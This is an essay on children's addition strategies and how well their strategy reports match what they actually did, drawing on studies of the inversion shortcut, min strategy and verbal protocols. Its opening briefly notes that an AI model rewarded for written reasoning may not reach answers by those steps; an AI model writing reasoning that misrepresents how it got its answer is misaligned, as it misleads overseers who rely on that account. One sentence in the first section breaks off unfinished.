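# What children's arithmetic strategies teach about grading the shown work of AI models

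## What strategies, strategy reports and graded steps are

In the psychology of arithmetic, a strategy is the procedure a person uses to get an answer, and a strategy report is what the person says about that procedure. Some children work out a sum one way and describe another, and psychologists can often detect the mismatch by comparing what children say with how long they take and what they visibly do. Developers of AI models face a similar difficulty when they reward a model for the reasoning steps it writes on the way to an answer, because the model may not have reached the answer by those steps.

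### Four ways to add 8 and 5

Children can work out 8 + 5 in several ways. A child can count out eight blocks, count out five more, and then count them all from one to thirteen, which psychologists call count-all. A child who knows a little more can start at 8 and count up five: 9, 10, 11, 12, 13. This is called the min strategy because starting at the larger number keeps the counting to a minimum. In decomposition, the child splits the 5, adding 2 to 8 to make 10 and then adding the remaining 3 to make 13. In retrieval, the child simply remembers that 8 + 5 is 13. *Materials count*, a study of addition in young children, describes a general shift over the first school years from count-all to counting on, and later to decomposition and retrieval, though a child may use several of these strategies during the same period.

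All four strategies give 13, so a teacher who sees only the answer cannot tell which one the child used. *Children's Spontaneous Additive Strategy Relates to Multiplicative Reasoning* reports on 31 fourth graders who were given a word problem that came to 8 + 7. Every child got it right, but some counted on, some worked from a double, and some broke a number apart to make ten.

Solution times give some evidence of a child's strategy, because counting takes time. If children always use the min strategy, their times should rise in a straight line with the smaller of the two numbers. Average times do rise that way, and for about fifteen years psychologists took this as proof that first and second graders add by the min strategy. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) explains why they were wrong. In an experiment published the year before, Siegler had timed children and asked them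 how they solved each sum. The children reported five approaches, and they reported the min strategy on only 36% of trials. Siegler then sorted the times by reported approach. On trials where children reported the min strategy, the min model accounted for 86% of the variation in solution times. On the other trials, it never accounted for as much as 40%. The reports therefore contained information about method that the answers lacked and that averaging the times had hidden.

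Children do sometimes misreport their strategies, however. In a later experiment by Siegler and Eric Jenkins, some four- and five-year-olds audibly started counting at the larger number, then immediately said that they had counted from one. When behaviour and explanation conflict, researchers commonly trust the behaviour. If a child counts on fingers and then claims to have just known the answer, both *The influence of home environmental factors on kindergarten children’s addition strategy use* and *Unpacking associations among children’s spatial skills, mathematics, and arithmetic strategies* record finger counting. This works only when the child does something the researcher can see or hear. If a child sits still and says "13", the researcher has only the child's explanation, and the coding rules matter more. The kindergarten study counts "I guessed" as retrieval, while the study of spatial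 skills codes guesses separately and excludes them from the analysis.

### Working, and accounts of working

Suppose a child's page reads "8 + 2 = 10, 10 + 3 = 13". The same page could have come from a child who needed those lines to reach 13, or from one who remembered 13 at once and filled in the lines afterwards because the teacher wanted to see working.

Spoken reports raise the same question, and their timing is easier to control. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) call a report concurrent if people say what is on their minds while they are attending to it, as when they are told, "Think aloud as you add." They call a report retrospective if people answer a question about thinking they have already done, such as "How did you get 13?"

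Both kinds of report can fail in two ways, which Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) distinguish in *The validity of verbal protocols*. A report may be inaccurate (psychologists say "nonveridical") because the person leaves out thoughts or adds some that never occurred. Asking for the report may also change how the person does the task, which is called reactivity. A reactive report can mislead even if it is perfectly accurate, because it describes a process that would not have happened had nobody asked. Researchers can test for reactivity by comparing people who talk with people who work in silence. Accuracy is harder to test because, as Russo and colleagues point out, nobody has a perfect record of the thinking to check the report against.

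### What people can report and what they infer

Ericsson and Simon built a theory of how people produce reports in order to work out which reports to believe. In their theory, people can report only what passes through short-term or working memory, the small store that holds whatever they are attending to. An adult adds 3 and 4 by retrieving the answer from long-term memory, so the person may attend to the 3, the 4 and the 7, but not to any step in between. Multiplying 17 by 45 produces intermediate results that the person can report, such as a carried 3 and a partial product of 315, before the total of 765. With practice, such intermediate results gradually stop passing through working memory. Ericsson and Simon compare a well-practised routine to a compiled computer program, which typically runs about ten times faster than the step-by-step version and no longer makes its intermediate results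 available.

A child who solves 8 + 5 by splitting it into 8 + 2 + 3 can mention the 10 they reached along the way, and a child who counts can list the numbers they counted. A child who retrieves the answer from memory can honestly report little more than "I just knew." But a child whose steps went by too fast to notice might say the same. The theory allows for strategies that people use but cannot describe, and in an experiment with problems of the form a + b − b, children used the shortcut of answering a, without adding or subtracting b, before they could report using it.

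The theory also predicts when asking will do harm. Saying aloud what is already in words should change nothing, and putting images into words should only slow people down. Asking for reasons, however, makes people come up with thoughts they would not otherwise have. In an experiment by Karpf that Ericsson and Simon review, 40 people thought aloud while learning to tell pairs of letters apart and 20 worked silently. Those who thought aloud solved about as many problems but took about 50% longer. In another experiment they review, Gagné and Smith made people state a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Those people needed fewer moves and later did better on a harder version. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, add that explaining pushes people towards orderly methods that are easier to communicate, whereas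 thinking aloud produces fragments like "carry the 2" and "fourteen". By that standard, the working that children write for a teacher is much closer to explaining than to thinking aloud.

Even plain thinking aloud can disrupt mental arithmetic. Russo and colleagues had 24 students work on four tasks. Thinking aloud lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when students added three three-digit numbers, and raised it by 20 points when they picked the better of two gambles. Ericsson and Simon had warned that talking might disrupt tasks that strain memory, which fits the addition result, but their theory didn't predict the change on the gambles. Each figure comes from only six students, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the results are enough to show that nobody should assume asking for working is harmless.

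The same experiment also compared thinking aloud with reporting afterwards. Students who thought aloud while adding made an average of 10.1 statements per problem. Students who added silently and then recalled their thoughts with only their answer in front of them made 7.6, which suggests they had forgotten some of their thoughts. But when they had the original problem in front of them, they made 13.3, more than the students who thought aloud. Some of the extra statements could be real thoughts that those students had no time to voice, but it is more likely that people looked at the problem and worked out what they must have done.

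Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had argued that this kind of reconstruction is normal when people explain their own judgments and choices. On their account, a person who has to say what caused a response works out what would plausibly cause it and reports that, rather than consulting a memory of the process. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet none mentioned position, and virtually all denied that it had mattered when the interviewer raised it. Nisbett and Wilson also retell an experiment by Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Most were stuck until Maier casually set one cord swinging. They then typically tied a weight to a cord and made a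 pendulum within 45 seconds, but less than a third credited the hint, even after persistent questioning. When Maier gave a useless hint before the useful one, people credited the useless one.

Their strongest evidence, to my mind the part most relevant to classrooms,

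## Children who use a shortcut before they can report it

Most of the people in Maier's cord experiment never credited the hint that had helped them. Second graders who discover a certain arithmetic shortcut usually do report it, but only after using it on a few problems.

The shortcut works on problems such as 18 + 16 − 16. Adding a number and then subtracting it changes nothing, so a child can answer 18 without calculating. Psychologists call this the inversion principle, and they call problems of the form A + B − B inversion problems. Siegler and Araya (2005), in *Advances in Child Development and Behavior*, describe a study by Bisanz and LeFevre in which only about 40% of children between first and fourth grade used the shortcut. Some children added and subtracted every number, which is called computation. Others used negation, in which they added B to A, typically on their fingers, then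 put all the fingers down at once and said "A".

A single solution time is usually weak evidence of a child's strategy. Inversion problems are an exception because computation is so much slower than the shortcut. Second graders count at about one number per second, so a child who counts up 16 from 18 needs around 16 seconds before starting the subtraction, and one who answers in two seconds can't have counted that way. An experimenter who times the answer and also asks the child how they got it has two separate pieces of evidence about the same trial.

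### Eight weeks of A + B − B

Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, collected both kinds of evidence from German second graders once a week for eight weeks. The study was microgenetic, meaning that researchers observe the same learners many times while a change is under way and classify every trial. The first session was a pretest with 10 inversion problems and 10 standard problems of the form A + B − C, where the shortcut doesn't apply. Siegler (2006), in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, reports that only the 31 of 39 children who did not use the shortcut in that session continued.

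Siegler and Stern randomly assigned the 31 children to two conditions. In sessions 2, 3, 4 and 6, children in the blocked condition got 20 inversion problems, while children in the mixed condition got 10 inversion problems and 10 standard ones. In sessions 5 and 7, both groups got the same half-and-half mixture. The last session added problems that looked similar to inversion problems. The shortcut gives the right answer on A − B + B but a wrong one on A + B + B.

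After each answer the experimenter asked the child how they had solved the problem. The time and the explanation together determined how Siegler and Stern classified the trial:

| Time to answer | Child said they had calculated | Child said they had not needed to |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds or less | Unreported shortcut | Reported shortcut |
| More than 4 seconds | Computation | Computation/shortcut |

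They identified negation separately, from what children said and did. They called fast answers that children explained by describing a calculation the "unconscious shortcut", but "unreported" is a safer word, because the rule establishes only that the child didn't mention the shortcut. Siegler and Araya acknowledge that inability to verbalize is their working definition of "unconscious" and that it has limits.

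Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut before they first reported using it. The pattern was clearest in the blocked condition. In the three trials just before their first report, children used the shortcut without reporting it on 80% of trials, compared with 9% over the whole experiment. Half the children in this condition reported the shortcut by the fourth trial after they started using it, and 80% did so within five.

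Children in the blocked condition sped up abruptly when they began using the shortcut. They averaged 12 seconds on the three trials before their first unreported use and 2.7 seconds on that first use. When they began to report the shortcut a few trials later, their times did not change. The classification rule accounts for part of the drop, because a trial longer than 4 seconds could not count as an unreported shortcut. But the rule did not require the earlier trials to average as much as 12 seconds. If the children had been speeding up gradually, those trials should have been closer to the 4-second cut-off.

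Children who had reported the shortcut kept using it for the rest of that session, but at the next session fewer than 35% used it on any of the first four trials. By the end of that session, more than 90% were using it again. Bower's *Learning in Waves* relays Siegler's summary of about 50 microgenetic studies, in which children who had found a better method often went back to older ones for a while.

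### The unconscious activation hypothesis

Siegler and Stern had predicted this order. Under their unconscious activation hypothesis, each strategy has a level of activation, which rises when the child meets problems that suit it. The child starts using the strategy before activation is high enough for them to report it.

If that is right, children who see only inversion problems should discover the shortcut sooner, take fewer trials to get from unreported to reported use, use it more consistently and extend it to more new problems. All four predictions held. In session 6, children in the blocked condition used the shortcut on 69% of trials, compared with 25% for children in the mixed condition.

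Most of these predictions would follow from any theory in which practice helps. The shorter gap between using the shortcut and reporting it is more specific to the hypothesis, but it has another possible explanation. Children in the mixed condition had to calculate on half of their problems, so "I added and took away" was often a true description of what they had just done. They may have kept giving that answer out of habit when they used the shortcut.

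The blocked group's advantage also disappeared by the next session, when both groups worked on the same mixture of problems and the figures were 34% and 32%. This is easier to explain if activation depends on recent problems than if the blocked group had come to understand inversion better.

The final session gives more reason to doubt that the children understood the shortcut. Children from the blocked condition used it on 65% of the new problems where it worked and on 66% of those where it didn't. Children from the mixed condition were somewhat more selective, at 38% and 28%. In the blocked sessions, a child who always said the first number would have been right every time, without noticing that the other two cancel out. Some of the fast answers may therefore reflect a cruder rule than the inversion principle. Either way, the children who gave them had stopped calculating, so their early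 reports that they had calculated were still inaccurate.

### Whether the children could have reported it

Children in the blocked condition reported the shortcut quite consistently for the rest of the session after first reporting it, which suggests that their earlier omissions weren't simply careless. If each child had a fixed chance of mentioning the shortcut whenever they used it, that chance would have to be low, since almost 90% of the children used it without mentioning it before their first report. They would then have kept leaving it out most of the time.

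A child might also know about the shortcut but not report it. These children had been taught to add and subtract at school, so when an adult asked how they got the answer, "I added them and then took it away" was the reply a teacher would expect. Saying "I just looked at the first number" might have felt like admitting to cheating.

Siegler and Araya reply that the same children almost always reported the shortcut three to five trials later, which would be unlikely if they had lacked the words or had thought the shortcut was an unacceptable answer. *Unconscious Insights*, an article by Siegler, uses the same fact to argue that the children had the verbal ability to describe what they were doing. The reply is convincing about verbal ability, because children's vocabulary doesn't improve much over five arithmetic problems. It is less convincing about acceptable answers, because a child could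 easily become bolder over five trials, especially after giving several quick answers that nobody objected to.

Later sessions give some evidence against the shyness explanation. Children who had reported the shortcut a week earlier often used it in the new session before they reported it again. They had already learned that it was acceptable to mention. An eight-year-old might forget that within a week, but the shyness explanation is weaker if it depends on such forgetting.

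Watchorn (2007) checked this more directly in a much larger study, *Inversion Use Among Students in Grades 2 - 4*. Watchorn gave 201 Canadian children problems such as 19 + 25 − 25, with a limit of 15 seconds. The numbers were large enough that children could hardly finish in time by calculating. After the timed problems, Watchorn showed each child 17 + 28 − 28, asked how they would solve it, and then asked whether they knew any other way.

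Of the 103 children who solved at least three of the four hard inversion problems, 91 named the shortcut first and 11 named computation. When Watchorn asked those 11 for another way, five described the shortcut. These five had probably been using it, yet they offered computation first, as the expected-answer explanation predicts. The other six never mentioned the shortcut, but Watchorn thinks they could probably use it too.

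The mismatch rate of 11 in 103 children is much lower than the rate Siegler and Stern found around the moment of discovery, but the two results are compatible. If the unreported stage lasts only about five trials, a single interview will miss it in most children. Watchorn also asked how children *would* solve a new problem, which a child can answer without remembering the previous ones.

The coding was also more generous. If a child said they would add 28, subtract 28 and know the answer was 17, Watchorn counted this as reporting the shortcut because the answer was right. Two coders agreed on only 89% of cases when they tried to separate these replies from clear statements of the shortcut, and on 96% when they combined the two categories. Some children who say "I added it and took it away" may be describing how the problem looks, not how they solved it.

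The exact placement of the 4-second cut-off affects few trials. In Siegler and Stern's experiment, 92% of solution times were either 4 seconds or less or 8 seconds or more, with about half in each group, so moving the cut-off to 5, 6 or 7 seconds would reclassify at most 8% of trials. In further support of the classification, Siegler and Araya note that children visibly calculated on 80% of the trials classified as computation and on none of those classified as shortcut. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Siegler's 2006 account defines shortcut trials partly by the absence of visible calculation.

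The cut-off does affect when a child is counted as first reporting the shortcut. If a child took 5 seconds and then explained that the numbers cancelled, the trial was classed as computation/shortcut and did not count as a reported shortcut. In the mixed condition, most children gave an answer like this before their first fast, reported use, so they had already put the shortcut into words before they were counted as reporting it. The blocked condition avoids this problem, because half the children there never gave a slow answer with a shortcut explanation and the rest did so only after their first fast, reported use. But that condition had only about 15 children.

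So children changed how they solved the problems before they changed how they described it, at least in the blocked condition. It is less certain that they were unable to describe the change. An experimenter could learn more by asking Watchorn's second question, "Is there any other way?", right after a child's first fast answer. A child who then described the shortcut may already have known about it, although the question might also have prompted the child to discover it.

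### How SCADS* simulates the discovery

Siegler and Araya built a computer simulation called SCADS* to show how children could use a shortcut before they can report it. SCADS* grew out of two earlier programs. The first, ASCM (Adaptive Strategy Choice Model), tracks how quickly and accurately each strategy has worked and favours those with the best results. It gives new strategies a bonus because they are likely to improve with practice. ASCM became faster and more accurate at addition, but it could not invent new strategies.

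Its successor, SCADS (Strategy Choice and Discovery Simulation), could discover new strategies. As a strategy becomes routine, SCADS uses the freed processing capacity to examine the steps it took on the last problem. It may delete a redundant step, or settle on one order for the steps if that order has worked better. A filter then rejects any proposed method that breaks the basic requirements of addition, for example by leaving out one of the numbers.

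SCADS* extends this to inversion problems. At the start, it can add and subtract slowly, and it can very quickly apply the fact that any number minus itself is zero. It also has a simple form of attention, a marker for the number it is working on. The marker starts on the left, so given 18 + 16 − 16, the program adds 18 and 16, then moves to the final 16 and subtracts it.

With practice, computation uses less of the program's capacity, so the program can interrupt itself and choose a strategy again. Spare capacity is greatest towards the end of a problem, so the first interruptions usually come when the program has finished adding and its attention has reached the final 16. It can then use 16 − 16 = 0 and answer 18. An observer would see it add the first two numbers and skip the subtraction, a strategy called negation.

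Priming then moves the interruptions earlier. When the shortcut solves a problem, it becomes stronger at the position where attention was, and some of that strength spreads to the numbers further left. It also helps that the program times the shortcut only from the moment it switches, so 6 seconds of adding followed by 3 seconds of the shortcut is recorded as a 3-second success for the shortcut. Soon the program interrupts itself in the middle of the addition, which looks like the computation/shortcut pattern. Eventually it compares the last two numbers before doing any arithmetic and answers 18 if they match. By then it has learned to treat a matching pair as the sign that the shortcut will work, and it has dropped the unnecessary subtraction.

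Between sessions, forgetting makes the strategies more equal in strength, so the program goes back to calculating at the start of the next session, as the children did. Because the shortcut keeps some of the strength it gained, the program returns to it sooner each time.

A separate rule, which Siegler and Araya call verbalization, determines whether the program can report a strategy. In Siegler's 2006 account, the program multiplies the number of times it has used the strategy by the strategy's average duration. It can report the strategy if the product exceeds a threshold.

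Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the threshold is 10. A method that takes 12 seconds scores 1 × 12 = 12 on its first use, so the program can report it at once. A method that takes 3 seconds scores 3, 6 and 9 on its first three uses, so the program can use it successfully but can't report it until the fourth use, when the score reaches 12.

The two accounts of the rule differ slightly. In Siegler and Araya's chapter, the program multiplies the number of uses by the duration of the strategy's longest operation, not by the average duration of the whole strategy, and the threshold varies at random from trial to trial. If the longest operation in the 3-second method took 1 second, the program would need 11 uses to pass a threshold of 10. In both versions, slow strategies are easier to report than fast ones.

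The first half of the rule, about duration, agrees with Ericsson and Simon's view that people can't report steps that go by too fast to enter working memory. The second half seems to conflict with their view that practice makes steps harder to report, because in SCADS* every use makes a strategy easier to report. Both could be true on different timescales. A child may need several uses to notice a new method, and may stop noticing its steps after thousands of uses. But the SCADS* rule wouldn't produce that later decline.

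### What the simulation's fit is worth

Siegler and Araya ran the program 50 times, with random variation to represent differences between children. It reproduced all nine main findings they had listed from the experiment. In the three trials before it first reported using the shortcut, the program used it without reporting it almost 60% of the time, compared with 7% overall. The children's figures were 80% and 9%.

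The program differed from the children in one important respect. On 30% of runs with blocked problems, it reported the shortcut the first time it used it, whereas only about one child in ten did so. Siegler and Araya suspect that they let the threshold vary too much, so that it was sometimes low enough for the program to pass immediately.

Siegler and Araya already had the nine findings when they built the program, and they added whatever mechanisms it needed to produce them. They did not tune the settings to get the closest possible match, but they included the verbalization rule because it would create an unreported stage, so the appearance of that stage is not evidence for the rule. Siegler claims only that the program is sufficient to produce many aspects of the children's behaviour. A child who knew about the shortcut but took a few trials to mention it would produce much the same data.

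The simulation is more useful for raising questions about what counts as a discovery. SCADS* generates the children's five patterns of behaviour from two strategies, computation and the shortcut, with the shortcut interrupting computation at different points. If children work the same way, a child who adds 18 and 16 and then skips the subtraction has already used the shortcut, late in the problem. Siegler and Araya leave open whether the discovery happens then, when the child first skips all the arithmetic, or when the child first reports doing so.

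### Preschoolers who discovered the min strategy

Nine years before the inversion study, Siegler and Jenkins watched younger children discover the min strategy of counting up from the larger number. The children could already add by count-all and by retrieval. For 11 weeks, the children had about three sessions a week of seven problems each, and the experimenter asked after every problem how they had solved it. *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses* (Jones and VanLehn, 1991) reports that seven of the eight children began to use the min strategy, apparently without anyone teaching it.

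Failure with their old methods did not prompt the children in Siegler and Jenkins's study to discover the min strategy. They first used it on problems including 4 + 1 and 5 + 2, and some had earlier solved the same problem by another method. Grupe and Bray (1997), in *Strategy Discovery in Kindergartners Solving Addition Problems*, followed 27 kindergartners for 12 weeks and also found that children made their discoveries while getting most answers right. But these kindergartners discovered the min strategy equally often on small, large and very large problems, whereas 71% of the discoveries in Siegler and Jenkins's study came on small ones.

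Most of the children first used an intermediate method. To add 3 and 5, they counted once from one to eight, without first counting out the 3 and the 5 separately. They never tried a method that breaks the rules of addition, such as counting the first number twice. To find out why, Siegler and Crowley later asked five-year-olds to judge how smart a puppet's methods were. Children who did not yet use the min strategy could still recognize it as a good method. They rated it much smarter than counting the first number twice, and slightly smarter than the count-all method they used most.

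Some of the children who discovered the min strategy understood its advantage straight away. They said that it saved counting, or praised themselves for a "smart answer". They were still slow to use it more widely, so being able to explain why the strategy was better was evidently not enough to make them use it. In the eighth week, Siegler and Jenkins introduced problems such as 2 + 23, which were practically impossible for these children to solve by count-all. Children who had already discovered the min strategy then used it much more, while the others tended to give up.

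Other children in the same study used the min strategy but said they had counted from one. Counting aloud is slow, and Jones and VanLehn note that solution times were longer than usual on the trials where children discovered the min strategy. Under the SCADS* rule, slow strategies are easy to report, so we would expect accurate reports from the start. Siegler and Araya designed the rule for inversion problems, so the misreports don't refute it, but speed can't be the only reason that children misreport a new method.

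Jones and VanLehn wrote a program that discovers the min strategy in a different way from SCADS. SCADS examines a record of the steps it has just taken. The Jones and VanLehn program gradually learns which conditions must hold before it can carry out each step, and drops the ones that turn out to be unnecessary. It needs to keep its solution path only until it has finished the problem and updated what it has learned. Both programs get from count-all to the min strategy through the same intermediate method, so matching the children's sequence of strategies doesn't show which program is closer to what children do.

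In both experiments, children who misreported the new strategy described the kind of method they had been using until then. Some said they had calculated and others said they had counted from one, though they had stopped doing so. A child would give the same report whether they hadn't noticed the change or had noticed it and described the old method anyway.

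## Children who say they remembered the answer

The children in the last section misreported a method they had only just found. Most school arithmetic is more routine. A seven-year-old answers "9" to 6 + 3 and, if the teacher asks how, says either "I counted" or "I just knew it". Psychologists have based much of their account of early arithmetic on those two replies.

When children say they counted, the claim is easier to check than when they say they remembered the answer, because young children often move their fingers or lips while they count. A child who remembers does nothing that anyone can see, but neither does a child who counts quickly and quietly.

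### What average solution times hide

Siegler's 1987 paper *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies* makes the main case for believing children's reports. It describes the experiment that discredited the min model. Most of the kindergartners, first graders and second graders in the experiment reported using at least three approaches, and the min model fitted their solution times well only when they reported using the min strategy.

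An invented example shows how the average can mislead. Suppose children solve 40% of trials by counting, which takes 1.5 seconds plus one second per count, and remember the answer on the other 60%, which always takes 2 seconds. If m is the smaller number, the average time in seconds is 0.4 × (1.5 + m) + 0.6 × 2, or 1.8 + 0.4m.

| Smaller number | Time when counting | Time when remembering | Average over all trials |
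|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.2 s |
| 2 | 3.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.6 s |
| 3 | 4.5 s | 2.0 s | 3.0 s |
| 4 | 5.5 s | 2.0 s | 3.4 s |

The children usually didn't count, and when they did, they took one second per count. A psychologist who saw only the last column would think that they counted on every trial and took 0.4 seconds per count.

Something like this may have happened in the experiment that made the min model famous. *On the problem-size effect in small additions* (Barrouillet and Thevenot, 2013) reports that in Groen and Parkman's 1972 study, first graders took about 0.41 seconds longer for each additional count. The second graders in the inversion experiment counted at about one number per second. First graders are unlikely to count more than twice as fast, but their average would look that fast if they had remembered many of the answers.

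The averages in the table form a straight line only because the children count on 40% of trials whatever the size of the sum. If they counted more often on larger sums, the averages would curve upwards. Ashcraft and Battaglia found such a curve in adults in 1978 and took it as evidence against counting. LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz later asked adults how they had solved each sum. Excluding doubles such as 3 + 3, adults reported remembering the answers to more than 80% of sums up to 10 but only 47% of larger ones. A change in the mixture of strategies could therefore explain at least part of the curve.

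Siegler's figures are good evidence that the children's reports were accurate. When children said they had counted, their times followed the smaller number more closely than the times for all trials together. If the children had made up their explanations, sorting the trials by explanation would have split them at random, and the min model would have fitted each group about equally well. The children may instead have judged from the delay and said "I counted" after any slow answer, but that would explain only why those trials were slow, not why they fitted the model better.

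The figures support reports of counting better than reports of remembering. The min model fitted the other trials poorly, but some children may still have counted silently and said they remembered.

### Comparing the child with an observer

Wu, Meyer and colleagues (2008), in *Standardized Assessment of Strategy Use and Working Memory in Early Mental Arithmetic*, compared what children said with what an adult observed. They gave 39 typically achieving and 20 low-achieving second and third graders 24 additions, using numbers from 2 to 19. They left out doubles and sums with 0 or 1 because even young children usually remember those. An experimenter noted any moving fingers, moving lips or audible counting, timed the answer, and then asked the child how they had got it.

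Wu and colleagues sorted both the children's accounts and the experimenter's observations into counting and retrieval, and used a statistic called kappa to measure how well the two agreed. Kappa corrects for chance by taking the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, and dividing the result by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. Two people who each call half the trials "counting" at random will agree on about half of them, so 50% agreement would give them a kappa of 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

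The result was .948. The children retrieved the answer from memory on roughly half the trials, so a score of .948 means that child and observer agreed about 97% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that children this age know which strategies they use and can report them accurately.

The figure is weaker evidence about retrieval than it seems. Observers can see a child count but can't see a child remember, so they presumably record a still child as having remembered the answer. If that child counted silently and then says "I remembered", the observer's record matches the child's report even though both are wrong.

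The experimenters may also not have relied only on what they saw. Some second and third graders must count silently and then say so. An experimenter who ignored the child's words would have missed this counting, and the most common disagreement would have been a child who reported counting when the experimenter had seen none. Instead, it was a child who claimed to have remembered the answer when the experimenter had noticed fluttering fingers or moving lips. Either nearly all the counting was visible, or the experimenters used the child's explanation to fill in what they had not seen. Wu and colleagues do not describe any step that kept the two judgements separate, such as having the experimenter decide which strategy the child had used before the child explained it.

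Other studies report a different kind of high agreement, between two adults judging the same evidence. In *Understanding arithmetic concepts*, two experimenters coded videos of children's solutions and explanations and agreed 94% of the time. In *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, two judges classified what children had said and agreed on 97% of problems. These figures show that adults interpret the evidence in the same way, but two judges can agree that "I remembered" means retrieval without knowing whether the child remembered.

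The scoring rules can also mistake silent counting for retrieval. In *Strategies in subtraction problem solving in children*, Barrouillet, Mignon and Thevenot (2008) studied 48 French third graders. They scored an answer as retrieved only if the child reported retrieval and the experimenter noticed no finger counting, whispering or lip movement. But they accepted "I found it in my head" as a report of retrieval, and a child who had counted silently could truthfully say the same.

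Barrouillet and colleagues point out that, oddly, Siegler found that five- and six-year-olds retrieved the answer to 58% of small subtractions, while Robinson found that fifth graders retrieved at most 37% on very simple ones. Children are unlikely to forget that much arithmetic in five years of school, so differences in scoring might help to explain the gap.

### What solution times can add

Wu and colleagues also tested how well solution times alone could separate counting from retrieval. The simplest method is to choose a cut-off time and label slower trials counting and faster ones retrieval. A low cut-off catches most of the counting but mislabels many remembered answers, while a high one does the opposite. An ROC curve plots this trade-off for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as the chance that a randomly chosen counting trial took longer than a randomly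 chosen retrieval trial. An AUC of .5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every counting trial was slower than every retrieval trial.

The AUC was .820, so counting was slower in about 82% of such pairs. The best cut-off for classifying single trials, 3.66 seconds, caught 78.7% of the counting trials but mislabelled 27.9% of the retrieval trials. In a set of 100 counting and 100 retrieval trials, it would get about 49 wrong, which is an accuracy of about 75% rather than 82%. It would probably do slightly worse with new children, because Wu and colleagues chose the cut-off to suit the trials they tested it on.

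In the inversion experiment, few answers took between 4 and 8 seconds, so a cut-off worked well. Answers to ordinary addition problems are harder to sort by time. A child who solves 19 + 2 by counting on from 19 needs only two counts and may finish well before the cut-off, while a child unsure of a remembered answer may take longer.

It's also unclear which trials the cut-off got wrong, because Wu and colleagues had only the children's reports and the experimenter's observations to go on. A slow "retrieval" might be slow recall, a silent count or a quick decomposition. Children were recorded as using methods other than counting and retrieval on only about 7% of trials, which seems low for sums as large as 25, so some may have said they remembered an answer when they had split up the numbers.

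The results for the low-achieving children are a more specific reason for doubt. Their AUC was .756, against .839 for the typically achieving children. Typically achieving children who retrieved more tended to be faster, while low-achieving children who retrieved more tended to be slower. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. Wu and colleagues suggest that the low achievers may have been counting silently on some of the trials classed as retrieval. If so, the kappa of .954 for this group did not reveal it. The comparison needs some caution because the paper's method section gives the group sizes as 31 and 28, not 39 and 20.

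Researchers can tell people which strategy to use instead of relying on their accounts of which one they chose. *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic* describes an experiment that did this. Participants were fastest when they retrieved the answer, slower when they decomposed the problem, and slowest when they counted. The experiment still relied partly on self-reports, because participants had to rate how well they had followed the instructions.

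Some tests count a fast answer as a remembered one. *Understanding arithmetic concepts* treats correct answers given within 3 seconds as known facts. *Does Multi-Component Strategy Training Improve Calculation Fluency Among Poor Performing Elementary School* uses the same limit but acknowledges that children could work out some answers in that time, for example from another sum they already know.

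Children's mistakes can also help check their reports. In *Third graders’ verbal reports of multiplication strategy use*, Jolles (2015) asked 106 Dutch third graders to solve simple multiplication problems and then say how they had done it. After allowing for differences in the problems and in the children's mathematical and verbal ability, Jolles found that the reports largely predicted speed, accuracy, errors and choice of strategy in the ways that earlier research would suggest. This is broader support than timing alone can give, although earlier researchers had relied on strategy reports to discover some of those patterns.

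Mistakes are also an imperfect guide to strategy. A child who works out 8 × 4 by adding fours may add one too few and get 28, or one too many and get 36. Siegler notes that children make the same kinds of mistakes when they retrieve answers from memory. In his model, each answer a child gives becomes more strongly linked to the problem, even when it is wrong. A child who says 28 may have miscounted the fours this time or may be remembering an earlier miscount.

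### Counting too fast to notice

Nearly all psychologists used to agree with adults who said they remembered the answer to 3 + 2. Barrouillet and Thevenot challenged this with data, originally collected for research on working memory, from 91 adults who had solved each of the 16 sums from 1 + 1 to 4 + 4 six times. The adults generally took longer when either number was larger, averaging 673 milliseconds on 2 + 1 and 768 on 2 + 4. For sums other than doubles, each extra unit in the total added about 20 milliseconds, although 4 + 3 was slightly faster than 4 + 2.

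Barrouillet and Thevenot suggest that adults still count, but very fast. To solve 3 + 2, a person might move three steps along a mental number line and then two more, so quickly that they notice only the 5 at the end. If this is right, people who say "I just knew it" are being honest but are wrong about how they got the answer.

The study did not ask people for their strategies, so some might have been counting slowly and deliberately. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016) checked for this in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*. They timed 90 students on every sum from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, six times each. A week later, the students solved each sum once more and reported how they had done it. The instructions described retrieval as remembering an answer that "comes spontaneously to your mind". An answer reached by automatic counting also seems to come spontaneously,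 so someone who counted this way would probably report retrieval.

Uittenhove and colleagues then looked only at the 51 students who said they had remembered all of the very small sums (those with both numbers from 1 to 4, excluding doubles) and at least 90% of all sums up to 10. They kept only the sums that each student claimed to have remembered.

| Sums that students said they remembered | Example | Extra time per unit of the total |
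|---|---|---|
| Both numbers from 1 to 4, not doubles | 3 + 2 | 47 ms |
| Doubles up to 5 + 5 | 4 + 4 | 8 ms |
| 1 plus a number from 5 to 9 | 7 + 1 | 7 ms |
| Other sums up to 10 | 6 + 3 | No reliable increase |

The size of the total mattered most on the very small sums, which is strange if the students remembered all these answers, because children learn those sums first and practise them most. Uittenhove and colleagues conclude that the students solved the very small sums by counting but probably remembered answers such as 6 + 3 = 9. They think automatic counting works only up to four because people can attend to only about four things at once.

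On the very small sums, each extra unit added 70 milliseconds for the third of these students with the lowest working memory scores, compared with 29 for the third with the highest. The two groups did not differ in this way on the other kinds of sum. Uittenhove and colleagues argue that the students must have gone through several steps on the very small sums, because small differences in speed add up when a process has many steps.

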